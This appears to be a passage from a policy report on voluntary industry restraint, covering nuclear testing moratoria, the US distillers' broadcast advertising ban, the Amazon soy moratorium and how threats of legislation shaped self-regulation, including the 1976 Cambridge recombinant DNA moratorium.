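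American officials later gave the order a more serious meaning. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, accused Russia and China of breaking their moratoria with nuclear tests. He said China had carried out one on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in Xinjiang. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, saw very little chance that the event was anything other than an explosion.

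Yeaw relied on a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a seismic station in Kazakhstan. He ruled out an earthquake and mining, and believed that China had muffled the explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This technique, called decoupling, gives the hot gas room to expand before it pushes on the rock, which weakens the seismic waves. Yeaw estimated the yield at ten tonnes if the explosion was not muffled, and more if it was. In ideal conditions a cavity can weaken the signal by a factor of about seventy, so the same recording could in principle come from an explosion of several hundred tonnes.

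Independent assessments have not confirmed the accusation. Floyd said the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both far too weak for the data to show what caused them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion and no unusual activity in satellite images of the site. China called the claims "outright lies" but, according to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira in *Nuclear Testing*, did not comment on the seismic events themselves.

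None of this clears China, because a small, muffled test might leave little more evidence than two faint tremors. The Hoover Institution points out that Yeaw may have seen intelligence that Floyd had not. But the State Department said in its April 2025 compliance report, almost five years after the event, that it had identified no new problems with the testing moratoria. The public accusation came only after Trump had ordered a return to testing. Washington may have declassified old evidence or reinterpreted it, and outsiders cannot tell which until Washington publishes more.

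The accusation against Russia concerns much smaller experiments. For years the State Department has said that some Russian work failed to meet the zero-yield standard, which forbids any supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger one. Experiments that barely cross this line are called hydronuclear tests, and the Hoover Institution puts their yield at up to about two kilograms of TNT. No seismic network could reliably detect an explosion that small. When a reporter asked in 2019 whether Russia was conducting such tests, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency replied that it had "the capability". Russia denies the charge.

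The three governments may not mean the same thing by "test". The treaty bans any nuclear explosion but does not define one. The United States, Britain and France say the ban means zero yield, and a Russian deputy foreign minister wrote in a co-authored 2017 article that it applied "whatever the yield". But neither Russia nor China has specified what its own moratorium covers. The United States itself took a looser view during the 1958–1961 halt, when its scientists carried out a few dozen hydronuclear experiments at Los Alamos that the government did not count as tests. In December 1959, Eisenhower had openly reserved the right to continue "laboratory-type experimentation".

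The ambiguity makes "an equal basis" hard to interpret. Matching the alleged Russian experiments would mean yields of up to about two kilograms, while matching the alleged Chinese test would mean at least ten tonnes, 5,000 times as much. In March 2026, DiNanno told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like (Reuters, *State Dept*, 2026). *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Kimball, 2026) describes an internal NNSA document from February that set the end of 2028 as the deadline for carrying out the president's order.

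The United States set off a large underground explosion in Nevada on 30 September 2026, but NNSA (2026) said it used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) connects it with the kind of muffled testing that Washington accuses China of conducting. The data may help analysts judge later events more confidently than they could judge the 2020 event.

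### The case for resuming tests

DiNanno and Yeaw argue that the United States faces an "intolerable disadvantage" if its rivals learn from small explosions while it abstains. Yeaw called the treaty a "fig leaf" because its monitors cannot detect the tests he believes are taking place. Some supporters of testing have broader aims. The Congressional Research Service cites a former Trump official who wanted to test new weapons to keep the U.S. arsenal ahead of those of China and Russia combined. In 2020, officials discussed a quick test to pressure both countries in arms talks.

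The argument about disadvantage is much stronger for tests of ten tonnes than for tests of two kilograms. The National Academies' 2012 study found that hydronuclear tests could be of some use to Russia but of limited value to the United States, which has better tools. Tests of one to 100 tonnes could help Russia, China and the United States check parts of their computer models, modernise their arsenals and develop low-yield weapons. If China has carried out such tests, it has probably learned something useful.

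Even so, the United States might gain less by copying China than it would lose if China then tested openly. Open testing could include the explosions of several kilotons that China would need for really new designs and cannot hide now. Experts told Losey (2025), in *Experts*, that they expected other countries to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. Russia has said repeatedly that it would respond in kind. In November 2026 its envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, according to Comănescu (2026), in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global*.

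This fear of what others would do supports the moratorium only while each government believes the others are mostly complying. If American officials are convinced that China and Russia already test, the threat of Chinese and Russian tests does much less to deter an American one. A false accusation could therefore do nearly as much harm as a real breach. Unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model, the nuclear powers have not agreed beforehand how a round of retaliation would end.

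Better verification would address the suspicion more directly. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, proposed that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments. The detectors could show whether a chain reaction had sustained itself, which seismometers cannot do at such low yields, and the three countries could start before the treaty enters into force. The countries would have to let rivals close to secret weapons work, and the detectors would not cover undeclared experiments or settle what happened at Lop Nur in 2020. But the detectors could show that the declared experiments stayed within the limit, and a government that refused to take part would give the others more reason to doubt its word.

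## Rivals outside the agreement in American liquor advertising

American distillers kept advertisements for whiskey, vodka and other spirits off the radio from 1936 and off television from 1948, although no federal law required them to. Unlike the nuclear powers, they never had trouble with secret breaches, because an advertisement only works if people notice it. Brewers and winemakers, who competed for the same drinkers, never joined the ban. In November 1996 the distillers' trade association dropped it for every member.

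### An olive branch after Prohibition

The Distilled Spirits Council, as the association is now called, dates its first advertising code to October 1934, less than a year after Prohibition ended. The radio ban followed in 1936, but there is no documented history of the reasons for it. Elizabeth Board, the council's spokeswoman, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Furor Brewing Over Seagram Plan for More TV Liquor Ads* that the distillers had only just got their licences back, were politically vulnerable and offered the ban as a conciliatory gesture. When television arrived, they treated it as "radio with pictures". Thomas Hemphill, writing in the free-market magazine *Regulation* (1998), agrees, and adds that brewers and winemakers faced less hostility and saw no need for a similar ban.

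The National Association of Broadcasters told stations in its own voluntary code not to accept liquor advertising. According to Broadcast Law Blog's *Will You Drink to That* (2007), most applicants for a station licence promised the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that they would follow the code, so in effect it bound them.

In 1961 Publicker Industries, a Philadelphia distiller outside the trade association, tried to get round both rules by advertising one whiskey on about 30 stations and another in more than 20 local markets. Broadcasting Telecasting's *Hard liquor advertising on radio-tv* (1961) reported that most of the stations were small and probably none followed the broadcasters' code. Some other stations refused the advertisements but admitted they saw nothing wrong with them. At a broadcasters' conference in 1958, 65% of those surveyed approved of another station's plan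 to take liquor advertising, but only 9% were taking any themselves. They feared that liquor commercials would provoke Congress into banning beer and wine advertising as well.

The trade association knew of no breach by a member in its first 25 years. But most stations would have refused to sell its members airtime for liquor advertisements, so the restraint was less demanding than their record suggests. The broadcasters abandoned their code in the early 1980s, after the Justice Department objected that parts of it restrained trade, but most stations continued to refuse liquor advertisements.

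### Falling sales and unrestricted competitors

By then the distillers were losing customers. The table gives gallons of pure alcohol per person aged 14 or older, from *Apparent per capita ethanol consumption, United States, 1977–2005*, a series by NIAAA, the federal alcohol research institute.

| Year | Beer | Wine | Spirits | Spirits as a share of all alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1.37 | 0.32 | 1.06 | 39% |
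| 1985 | 1.33 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 34% |
| 1990 | 1.34 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 31% |
| 1996 | 1.23 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 29% |

Consumption of spirits fell by 41% between 1979 and 1996, while beer fell by 10%. These estimates come from sales, tax and shipment records and assume that each type of drink has a fixed strength. *Apparent Per Capita Alcohol Consumption* (Lakins, Williams and colleagues, 2005) mentions research suggesting that spirits became weaker in the 1980s, so the real decline in spirits may have been slightly larger.

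Meanwhile, television had become the brewers' main advertising medium. They spent $626 million on it in 1995, nearly three times the $227.6 million that distillers spent on all advertising, according to trade council figures in the Los Angeles Times (1997).

The ban may not have caused much of the distillers' decline. Industry analysts also blamed healthier habits, stricter attitudes to drink-driving and a general move away from strong drinks. Whiskey accounted for most of the lost volume, while vodka, rum and tequila gained market share under the same ban. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had found no reliable evidence that advertising significantly affected how much people drank. But the distillers complained of losing customers to beer, and advertising could cause that without changing total drinking.

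### From brandy advertisements to the vote of 1996

The first breach caused little trouble. Allied Domecq advertised Presidente brandy on several Spanish-language channels for about five years before Seagram's campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hard-Liquor Firms Urged to Stay on Wagon*. Other distillers may have found these advertisements easy to ignore because they reached a separate audience.

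Britain's distillers had also voluntarily kept spirits advertising off television since commercial television began there. United Distillers submitted a script for a Bell's whisky commercial, and the body that cleared advertisements dropped its rule against spirits commercials from 1 June 1995 (Goldberg, 1995, *Ban on Advertising Spirits to Be Lifted*).

That autumn, executives at Seagram, a large Canadian distiller, wrote a 27-page memorandum setting out a plan to leave the American ban. They wanted to reach drinkers under thirty, and had evidence that television had increased sales of other products. They decided to begin quietly on cable and local stations rather than announce that they were leaving. One risk they listed was that stations might refuse the advertisements for fear of public criticism and new regulation.

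Seagram's first commercial, for Crown Royal whiskey, ran on cable in March 1996 during a little-watched equestrian event. In June the company showed it on KRIS-TV, an NBC affiliate in Corpus Christi, Texas. In the commercial, one dog carries an obedience-school diploma and a second, the "valedictorian", carries a bottle of Crown Royal. Critics questioned whether a graduation joke shown in June was aimed at young people.

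The White House urged distillers on 14 June to keep to the ban, and President Clinton repeated the request on the radio the next day. Representative Joseph Kennedy's bill to make the ban law stalled. Seagram's commercials stopped after about a month, but the company started a larger campaign in the autumn. The Los Angeles Times' *Seagram Plans More TV Ads for Whiskey* reported that the makers of Jack Daniel's and Smirnoff said they too were inclined to end the ban.

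Another distiller, the maker of Baileys, had its advertising agency ask local television stations about running liquor commercials. On 7 November 1996 the council's eight-member policy board, representing companies with about 90% of American spirits sales, voted unanimously to end the ban on radio and television advertising. The council said it wanted to "end discrimination against distilled spirits products". Two days later, in *The President's Radio Address*, Clinton told the companies to "get back on the ban", but he had no legal power to make them.

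### Why the association did not punish Seagram

There is no sign that the association tried to discipline Seagram. It could have expelled the company, but Seagram would then have been free to advertise as an outsider, as Publicker had been. Punishing Seagram might also have created an antitrust problem, since the Justice Department had already challenged the broadcasters' code.

Threatening to resume advertising in response would not have worked either. Seagram said openly that it wanted distillers to have the same access to television as brewers, and its competitors wanted that too. In the cartel model's terms, the members seem to have come to prefer open competition (C) to joint restraint (R).

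Changing the rule also spread the political blame among the companies. Seagram had taken most of the criticism for going first, and some of its competitors had supported its right to advertise but said they had no plans to advertise themselves. After the vote, a company could advertise without breaking a promise to the others. The council kept its restrictions on content, such as a ban on cartoon characters, and in April 1997 it proposed a common code for beer, wine and spirits, which the brewers did not support.

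The risk of a new law had fallen too. In May 1996 the Supreme Court struck down Rhode Island's ban on advertising liquor prices, which made a federal ban on liquor commercials harder to defend. In July 1997 the FCC split two to two on whether to open an inquiry. Some analysts thought distillers could benefit even from a crackdown, because it might also take beer off the air and put the liquor, beer and wine industries on equal terms.

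### The networks hold out

After the distillers ended their ban, they still did not get onto national television. ABC, CBS and Fox said they would refuse liquor commercials, NBC advised its stations to do the same, and several large cable channels also refused. The FTC's *Alcohol Advertising Expenditures* reports that broadcasting received only 2.2% of distillers' advertising money in 1997, up from 0.1% in 1990. The broadcasters' refusal was therefore still preventing most of the advertising a year after the distillers gave up their own restraint.

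Local stations began accepting liquor advertisements before the networks did. MediaPost's *Liquor Ads On Network* reported that by early 2002 about 400 local stations, reaching 67% of American households, were running them. The networks had more to lose because they sold so much advertising to brewers.

NBC broke with the other networks in December 2001, during an advertising recession, by making a deal under strict conditions with the company that owned Smirnoff vodka. TVWeek's *NBC to advertise hard liquor during late-night* (2001) reported that at least 85% of the audience had to be 21 or older and that actors had to be at least 30. For the first four months, the company could run only messages about responsible drinking. It could then advertise its products but had to give at least a fifth of its airtime to such messages.

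NBC withdrew on 20 March 2002, and the product advertisements never ran. The American Medical Association had attacked the network in a full-page newspaper advertisement, and the other networks had not followed NBC's lead. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *NBC ditches plan to run liquor commercials* (2002) quotes NBC as saying that the House and Senate commerce committees had asked it to reconsider or face hearings. According to TVWeek's *Alcohol ad hangover* (2002), the Senate committee had also told NBC that it would explore legislation.

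*NBC's Plans for Liquor Ads Have Dried Up* (Los Angeles Times, 2002) reported that NBC had hoped for more than $100 million from liquor advertising, while the broadcast networks earned over $1 billion a year between them from beer and wine. If NBC received a quarter of that, a 40% chance of losing it would have cancelled out the expected gain. A spokesman for the House committee's chairman said Congress would not impose restrictions, so NBC was unlikely to lose all of it. But hearings could have led NBC to lose some beer advertising, and television executives also worried about losing support in Congress for deregulation. Distillers suspected that brewers had pressed NBC to withdraw, though MediaPost found this hard to confirm.

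NBC was more vulnerable than Seagram because critics could threaten the beer advertising it already sold, while distillers had almost no television advertising to lose.

The networks gradually began accepting liquor advertising as that balance changed. NBC's New York station ran a late-night Bacardi commercial in November 2007. During the recession that followed, stations owned by CBS and others showed an Absolut vodka commercial in prime time during the 2009 Grammy Awards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TV turning to alcohol, sex to fill empty time*. *Hard Time* (Schultz, 2012) reported that by May 2012 all three of the oldest networks accepted liquor advertising late at night. NBC required 90% of the audience to be of legal drinking age. The networks' refusal had lasted about fifteen years longer than the distillers' own ban.

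### Whether Seagram or the brewers ended the ban

Clinton blamed the companies that had broken the ban, and the timing partly supports his view. Brewers had been free to advertise throughout the ban, and distillers had been losing market share since at least 1970, yet the American association kept its rule until Seagram, a major member, openly ignored it. If Seagram had complied, the ban might have lasted several more years.

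But Seagram's campaign was too small to have taken many customers from other distillers by November 1996. If the other distillers had mainly feared losing sales to Seagram, they could have pressed it to stop, and the White House would have helped. Several of them said they wanted the same access as brewers, and the board's vote was unanimous. Competition with beer therefore better explains why nobody defended the ban, though Seagram's decision mostly explains when it ended.

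Publicker was an outsider, and the ban easily survived its campaign. The brewers were not outsiders in the strict sense, because the ban covered only the advertising of spirits and they had none to advertise. But the distillers' customers could switch to other types of drink, and the agreement would have had that weakness even if every distiller in the country had complied perfectly.

The ban may have done the distillers less commercial harm than they believed. Consumption of spirits per person barely changed for several years after 1996, then rose from 0.64 gallons of pure alcohol in 2001 to 0.70 in 2005, while the networks were still refusing the advertisements. By 2023 it had reached 1.08 gallons, compared with 0.99 for beer, which it had overtaken, according to federal figures reported by VinePair (2025). However, the number of spirits commercials on cable tripled between 2001 and 2007,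 so television may still have helped the recovery.

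## Buyers who refuse to buy in the Amazon soy moratorium

Soy traders in the Brazilian Amazon had much less to fear from outside competition than the American distillers did. The companies that agreed not to buy soybeans from newly cleared rainforest handled about 90% of the region's crop, and their pact survived almost twenty years of competition between them. Most of them left the pact in early 2026, when the state of Mato Grosso withdrew tax benefits from companies that took part.

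### How the pact worked

In 2006 Greenpeace campaigned against soy grown on cleared rainforest, and international customers, particularly in Europe, threatened to boycott soy traders. Abiove, which represents Brazil's vegetable oil industry, and Anec, which represents its grain exporters, responded by promising that their members would not buy soy grown on Amazon land cleared after July 2006. They later moved the cut-off date to 22 July 2008. The largest traders took part, including Cargill, Bunge, ADM, China's Cofco and Brazil's Amaggi.

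*The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the members meant the pact to be temporary and kept extending it for short periods. In 2016 they agreed to continue it until they themselves judged that Brazil's wider protection of its forests was good enough.

AP's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur deforestation* describes how the members checked compliance by using satellite images and the government's farm register to find farms with new clearing. Traders had to stop buying from those farms, and independent auditors reviewed their supplier lists every year. One monitoring system served the whole industry, which was cheaper than a separate system for each company and let every trader see which farms its rivals were supposed to avoid.

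The farmers who cleared the land were not members of the pact, but they could sell soy grown on newly cleared forest only to the few buyers outside it. A trader in the pact that secretly bought this soy would have gained some supply, but an auditor might have found out, and angry customers could then have singled that company out. The traders were therefore probably in something close to an assurance game.

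The pact also required little of the traders, because farmers didn't need newly cleared forest to grow more soy. They could plant on 9.7 to 15 million hectares of land cleared before the cut-off, much of it former cattle pasture. The Amazon's soy area more than tripled during the moratorium, and the traders expanded their business there. By the standard Downs and colleagues proposed for treaties, the traders' cooperation was not very deep. Most of the cost fell on landowners who wanted to clear forest, and they had never agreed to the pact.

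### How much forest it saved

Before the moratorium, farmers cleared forest to plant nearly a third of the new soy in the Amazon. Afterwards the share fell almost to zero, according to a 2015 study by Gibbs and colleagues in *Science*, which Rausch and colleagues cite. This shows that the traders' rule changed where farmers planted soy, but it can't show how much forest the rule saved, because a farmer could plant soy on old pasture and clear forest for cattle instead.

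*Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this problem by looking at all clearing in areas where soy might expand, whatever the owner did with the land. The study compared clearing there with clearing elsewhere, before and after 2006, to separate the pact's effect from that of government policy. It estimated that the moratorium reduced deforestation in those areas by 35% in its first ten years, saving about 1.8 million hectares. Supporters often cite a larger figure, a 69% fall in deforestation between 2009 and 2022 in the municipalities the pact monitored. But that figure compares only two dates, so it also includes the effects of other changes, such as stronger law enforcement.

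The moratorium did not cover the Cerrado, the savanna south and east of the rainforest, where Brazilian law lets owners clear much more of their land. Some of the clearing that the pact prevented in the Amazon probably moved there. Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022) used an economic model of land use and trade to estimate that extra clearing elsewhere in Brazil offset 43% to 50% of the forest saved by the soy industry's existing and proposed policies against deforestation. If the same share applied to the moratorium alone, its net saving in the first decade would be about one million hectares instead of 1.8 million.

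The farmers' association Aprosoja relied on a study by the Brazilian Institute of Competition and Innovation, which concluded that the moratorium had not reduced deforestation. Repórter Brasil (2026) found academics who disputed the study's methods. Researchers on the other side also have a stake in the dispute. The 2026 paper has co-authors from WWF and Greenpeace, which helped run the moratorium and defended it in court, and WWF funded part of the research. The earlier studies passed peer review before the court case began, so they are better evidence than either side's more recent work.

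### The farmers' case

Brazil's Forest Code requires landowners in the Amazon to preserve 80% of their property and lets them clear the other 20%. The moratorium excluded soy grown on newly cleared land, even if the clearing was legal. Farmers objected that a group of companies, under pressure from foreign customers, had overruled a law passed by Brazil's elected representatives. Lucas Beber, who leads Aprosoja in Mato Grosso, told AP that the pact served a European market that now takes less than 14% of Brazil's soy exports.

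Separating landowners who already grow soy from those who don't makes it easier to judge how much farmers lost. Rausch and colleagues give these estimates for the Amazon.

| Land | Million hectares |
|---|---|
| Land on soy farms where growers could expand without breaking the pact | 1.7 |
| Soy-suitable land that owners cleared legally after the cut-off | 0.74 |
| Forest on soy farms that owners could still clear legally | 0.06 |
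| Soy-suitable forest on all private property that owners could still clear legally | 9.1 |

The typical soy farmer lost little, since existing farms had far more already cleared land to expand onto than forest left to clear. The researchers also found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received in markets under the moratorium and in nearby markets outside it. But an average price can't show what happened to someone who had cleared land legally and then found that hardly anyone would buy soy from it. The pact discouraged clearing by making 9.1 million hectares of private forest less valuable, which gave many landowners who had never grown soy a reason to oppose it.

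Conservationists reply that the Forest Code is no replacement for the moratorium because so many landowners break it. A study by the Instituto Centro de Vida, a Brazilian research group, found that 91% of the clearing in the Amazon in the year to July 2024 was illegal, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit Soy Moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon*. An owner who breaks the code can often return to compliance later, but the moratorium permanently barred its members from buying soy grown on land cleared after its cut-off date.

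### Two ways to attack the pact

Opponents of the moratorium complained to CADE, Brazil's competition authority, through the lower house's agriculture committee, whose chairman grows soy. CADE reviewed the complaint for a year, then opened a case against 30 traders in August 2025 (MLex, *Brazil's CADE investigating Soy Moratorium over cartel allegations*, 2025). It also gave the traders ten days to suspend the pact or face large fines (Mano, *Brazil regulator suspends soy moratorium, orders probe of exporters*, 2025).

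Bloomberg's *Brazil Regulator Agrees to Keep Amazon Soy Ban Through 2025* (2025) reported that on 30 September CADE's tribunal suspended the order until the end of the year to give companies and government agencies time to reach an understanding. In November Flávio Dino, a Supreme Court judge, froze all the cases about the moratorium, including CADE's, until his court had ruled.

In 2024 Mato Grosso, which grows more soy than any other Brazilian state, passed a law that denied tax benefits and public land to companies that join agreements stricter than the Forest Code. Supreme Court Justice Flávio Dino suspended the law that December but later allowed the part on tax benefits to take effect on 1 January 2026.

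Even by the lower of two estimates, the traders stood to lose a lot of money by staying in a pact that rivals are free to leave. A preliminary audit put their benefits at about 4.7 billion reais ($840 million) for 2019 to 2024, or roughly 0.8 billion reais a year, according to UkrAgroConsult's *Major soybean traders may exit Amazon protection pact*. ADM and Bunge each received about 1.5 billion reais, or around $45 million a year per company. Beber, citing state estimates, put the benefits at 4 billion reais a year, five times the audit's figure.

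On 5 January the governor of Mato Grosso announced that Abiove and the major traders were leaving the moratorium. Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* (2026) found that Abiove and about two-thirds of the participating companies no longer appeared on its website. Nobody formally ended the pact, and the remaining third could continue it. But André Lima, an official at the Environment Ministry, told AP that it was over because only one side remained.

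The tax law explains the timing of the traders' exit better than the competition case does, because the case was on hold when they left. But the traders still faced a risk of fines and compensation claims, which may have made the decision to leave easier.

Adding a penalty to the earlier assurance game shows why the tax law was so effective. In that game, each company earned 4 if both refrained, 2 if it resumed alone and 1 if both resumed. Suppose a government now takes x from any company that refrains. Each company then earns 4 − x if both refrain, so once x is above 2, a company does better by resuming even if its rival refrains. If x is between 2 and 3, both would still prefer a joint halt to open competition, but each would gain by leaving first, so the government has turned the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. If x is above 3, they would rather abandon the halt together. In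 either case, the agreement will fail even if the companies trust each other completely and can monitor each other perfectly.

Mato Grosso could impose such a cost because the traders needed its soy. Its government also had good reason to listen to landowners, who had votes and a powerful lobby. The moratorium gave the farmers who bore most of its cost no way to change its terms, so they turned to the state government.

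### Why competition law may treat restraint as a cartel

A single trader can refuse to buy soy from cleared land. Competition authorities worry when rival buyers agree to refuse it together, because a supplier turned away by one cannot sell to the others. In a Senate hearing recorded in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026), a speaker said CADE had viewed the arrangement as a cartel because the traders imposed purchase conditions and excluded suppliers.

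The moratorium was effective because it covered a large share of buyers and they all applied the same rule, but these features also made it look like a cartel. With only a small share of buyers, or a different rule for each, farmers could have sold elsewhere and the forest would have had much less protection. Competitors that halt an activity for safety, including AI companies, may face the same difficulty.

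An ordinary buyers' cartel pushes prices down, so Rausch and colleagues take the lack of any price difference as evidence that the traders were not fixing prices. That answers only part of the complaint, because excluding a supplier can cause harm even if everyone else receives the normal price. De Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner (2026), in *Reviver a Moratoria da Soja*, wanted to close the pact's loopholes instead of ending it. They argued that CADE's action sent the message that only the state is responsible for protecting the environment.

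The Supreme Court sent the dispute to mediation in March 2026, but the parties could not agree, and the court ruled on 12 August. The majority held that the moratorium was constitutional and ended the cases against it, including CADE's. Dino wrote that the pact was in no way a competition offence, according to TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja*. Three judges thought CADE should decide that question, and one of them, Dias Toffoli, said he considered the pact a cartel. He also worried about small and medium-sized producers who could legally grow soy on their land but could not sell it.

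The court also upheld the tax laws of Mato Grosso and another state, Rondônia, ruling that a state may attach conditions to its tax benefits. Only the court's president, Edson Fachin, thought the laws unconstitutional, because they used taxes to penalise companies for protecting the environment more than they were legally required to. Companies may therefore revive the moratorium, but the two states may deny them tax benefits if they do.

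### What has replaced it

Ámbito's *Alerta ambiental* reports that Abiove's president thought its members were unlikely to rejoin even after the ruling. Most of the companies that left still have public commitments to reduce deforestation, but each now applies its own. A trader can sell deforestation-free soy to customers who ask for it and send the rest elsewhere. In *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia*, Garattoni (2026) reports a WWF researcher's warning that the market could split this way, with about 15% of the soy going to the European Union free of deforestation and nobody checking the rest.

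Rausch and colleagues expect the end of the moratorium to add 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, plus or minus 0.67 million. It is too early to check this forecast. Deforestation was at its lowest level in a decade when the traders left, and Lima thought it could keep falling, though more slowly, if the government maintained enforcement.

Leaving the moratorium may also hurt Brazilian exporters. In June 2026 the US Trade Representative cited the Mato Grosso law when it decided that Brazil deserved a 25% tariff. It reasoned that the state's pressure on voluntary policies gave its producers an unfair advantage.

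One possible replacement is a public list of farms with no clearing since 2008, which a 2023 decree already authorises the Environment Ministry to publish. Traders could then each apply the same standard without agreeing on a list with their competitors. This might reduce the risk of another cartel case, but a trader that refused soy from legally cleared land could still lose its tax benefits in Mato Grosso.

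## The threat of legislation

Mato Grosso's lawmakers helped end the soy moratorium by making it expensive for companies to follow. Lawmakers can also support voluntary restraint by threatening companies with something worse if it fails, as congressional committees did before NBC gave up its plan for liquor commercials in 2002.

### How likely a law has to be

Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, set out the choice facing a company that can take safety measures now or wait to see whether the government requires them. Leaving aside subsidies, lawsuits and any extra sales, the company should act voluntarily if

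cost of acting voluntarily ≤ r × cost of the law

where r is the probability that the law will come if the company waits. The law may cost more because it can dictate how a company meets the standard as well as the standard itself.

Suppose a voluntary halt would cost a company 30 and a law would cost it 100. The expected cost of waiting is 100 times the chance that the law passes, so the company accepts the halt if that chance is at least 0.3. A harsher law isn't necessarily a stronger threat. If lawmakers proposed one that would cost the company 200, but its severity cut the chance of passage from 0.3 to 0.1, the expected cost of waiting would fall from 30 to 20 and the company would wait rather than halt.

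If a company also risks lawsuits, a weaker threat of legislation can be enough to make it accept a halt. If the halt would also save the company an expected 20 in damages for accidents, it would accept whenever r was at least 0.125. The lawyers at Asilomar frightened the scientists by warning them of this kind of liability.

The formula holds only if a voluntary halt removes the threat completely. If the halt only lowers the probability of a law from 0.5 to 0.3, it saves the company 20 on average, which is less than the 30 it costs. Lawmakers therefore have to persuade companies that they won't legislate if the halt works, which is difficult when a bill's sponsor can't commit the rest of the legislature.

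### Why one company may ignore a threat to all

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) found that free-riding can make an agreement less likely when several companies are involved. Suppose ten companies face the same threat of a law that would cost each of them 100, and each company that refuses to halt raises the probability of the law by 0.05. If they all refuse, the probability is 0.5 and each expects to lose 50, so every company would prefer a joint halt at a cost of 30. But if one company leaves the halt, it saves 30 and adds only 5 to its own expected loss. A company will comply only if leaving would raise the probability by at least 0.3.

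Some companies may still comply if the industry has to meet a joint target. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled identical firms that must keep their total emissions under a limit or all pay a tax. In a simplified version, meeting the target costs 300 in total, however many firms share the work, and the tax costs each firm 100. Ten firms could pay 30 each. If one left, the other nine would still meet the target, because paying about 33 each is better than paying the tax. Firms keep leaving until three remain, each paying 100, while the other seven pay nothing. If one of the three left, all ten would face the tax. In the model, full participation is never stable, but there is always a stable group large enough to meet the target.

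A moratorium on dangerous work can't rely on a group of especially careful members, because extra caution in one laboratory doesn't make up for a forbidden experiment in another. But if lawmakers would respond to a single breach, every member's compliance matters, so a threat to the whole industry can work almost as well as a threat to one company.

### What makes a threat credible

Segerson warns that a government must be prepared to carry out its threat if the voluntary approach fails. Political scientists similarly describe self-regulation as working in the "shadow of hierarchy", meaning that private groups bargain more seriously when the state could decide for them. In *Legislative Threats* (2008), the legal scholar Guy Halfteck treats such threats as a way of governing in their own right, because they can change behaviour even if no law is passed.

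A bill is more threatening if it has a powerful sponsor, enough votes and a good chance of surviving in court. The distillers had less to fear after the Supreme Court's 1996 decision on liquor advertising, whatever individual members of Congress wanted. Lawmakers also need to be able to tell when restraint has failed, which is much easier with commercials than with laboratory experiments.

Companies can also try to weaken the threat instead of complying. In Glachant's *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (2003), both the proposed rule and its chance of becoming law depend on the political process. Suppose the ten companies could cut the probability of a law from 0.5 to 0.1 by each spending 10 on lobbying. Each would expect to lose 20, made up of the 10 spent on lobbying and an expected 10 from the law, which is less than the 30 that a halt would cost. Companies can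 free-ride on lobbying too, but a trade association can organise it without policing its members' research.

### The Cambridge moratorium of 1976

Molecular biologists faced threats of legislation from both a city and Congress soon after Asilomar. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, rated P3, the second-highest containment level in the NIH guidelines. Some of its biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald. They found an ally in the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been feuding with the university for years.

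Vellucci proposed keeping recombinant DNA experiments out of the city for at least two years. On 7 July, after two crowded hearings, the city council settled for a three-month moratorium on work that needed P3 or P4 containment. It asked the universities to comply in good faith, and there is no known breach. The council had never regulated research of this kind, but it could pass an ordinance, and a university can't easily move to another city.

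The council appointed a review board of local residents, including a nurse, a nun and a structural engineer, and extended the moratorium for another three months while the board worked. In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines with additional safeguards. The council turned the board's recommendations into an ordinance in February. The ordinance banned P4 research and, unlike the NIH guidelines, covered private companies as well as universities.

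The moratorium therefore ended in binding rules after about seven months, much like the scientists' own pause. At Asilomar, scientists judged the risks of their own work while reporters watched. In Cambridge, the decision fell to residents who had no stake in the experiments. Scientists on both sides had to persuade them, and they let most of the research go ahead. In Cambridge, at least, the fear that ordinary people would ban what they didn't understand was exaggerated.

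### The congressional bills of 1977

Events in Cambridge made a national law more attractive to many scientists because it could keep individual cities from writing their own rules. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that existing laws could not cover all recombinant DNA research and recommended a new law. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills and resolutions on the subject over two years.

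Representative Paul Rogers wanted to leave the federal health department in charge and limit the power of states and cities to set stricter rules. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would instead have created an independent commission, with most members from outside the field, and given local governments more freedom. Scientists who had accepted the idea of a law mostly disliked Kennedy's bill because it could have brought both a new federal regulator and more ordinances like the one in Cambridge.

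Researchers quickly organised against strict legislation. More than 100 participants at a research conference in June signed an open letter warning Congress against excessive regulation. The American Society for Microbiology lobbied for a milder law, and several universities sent people to Washington to argue for one.

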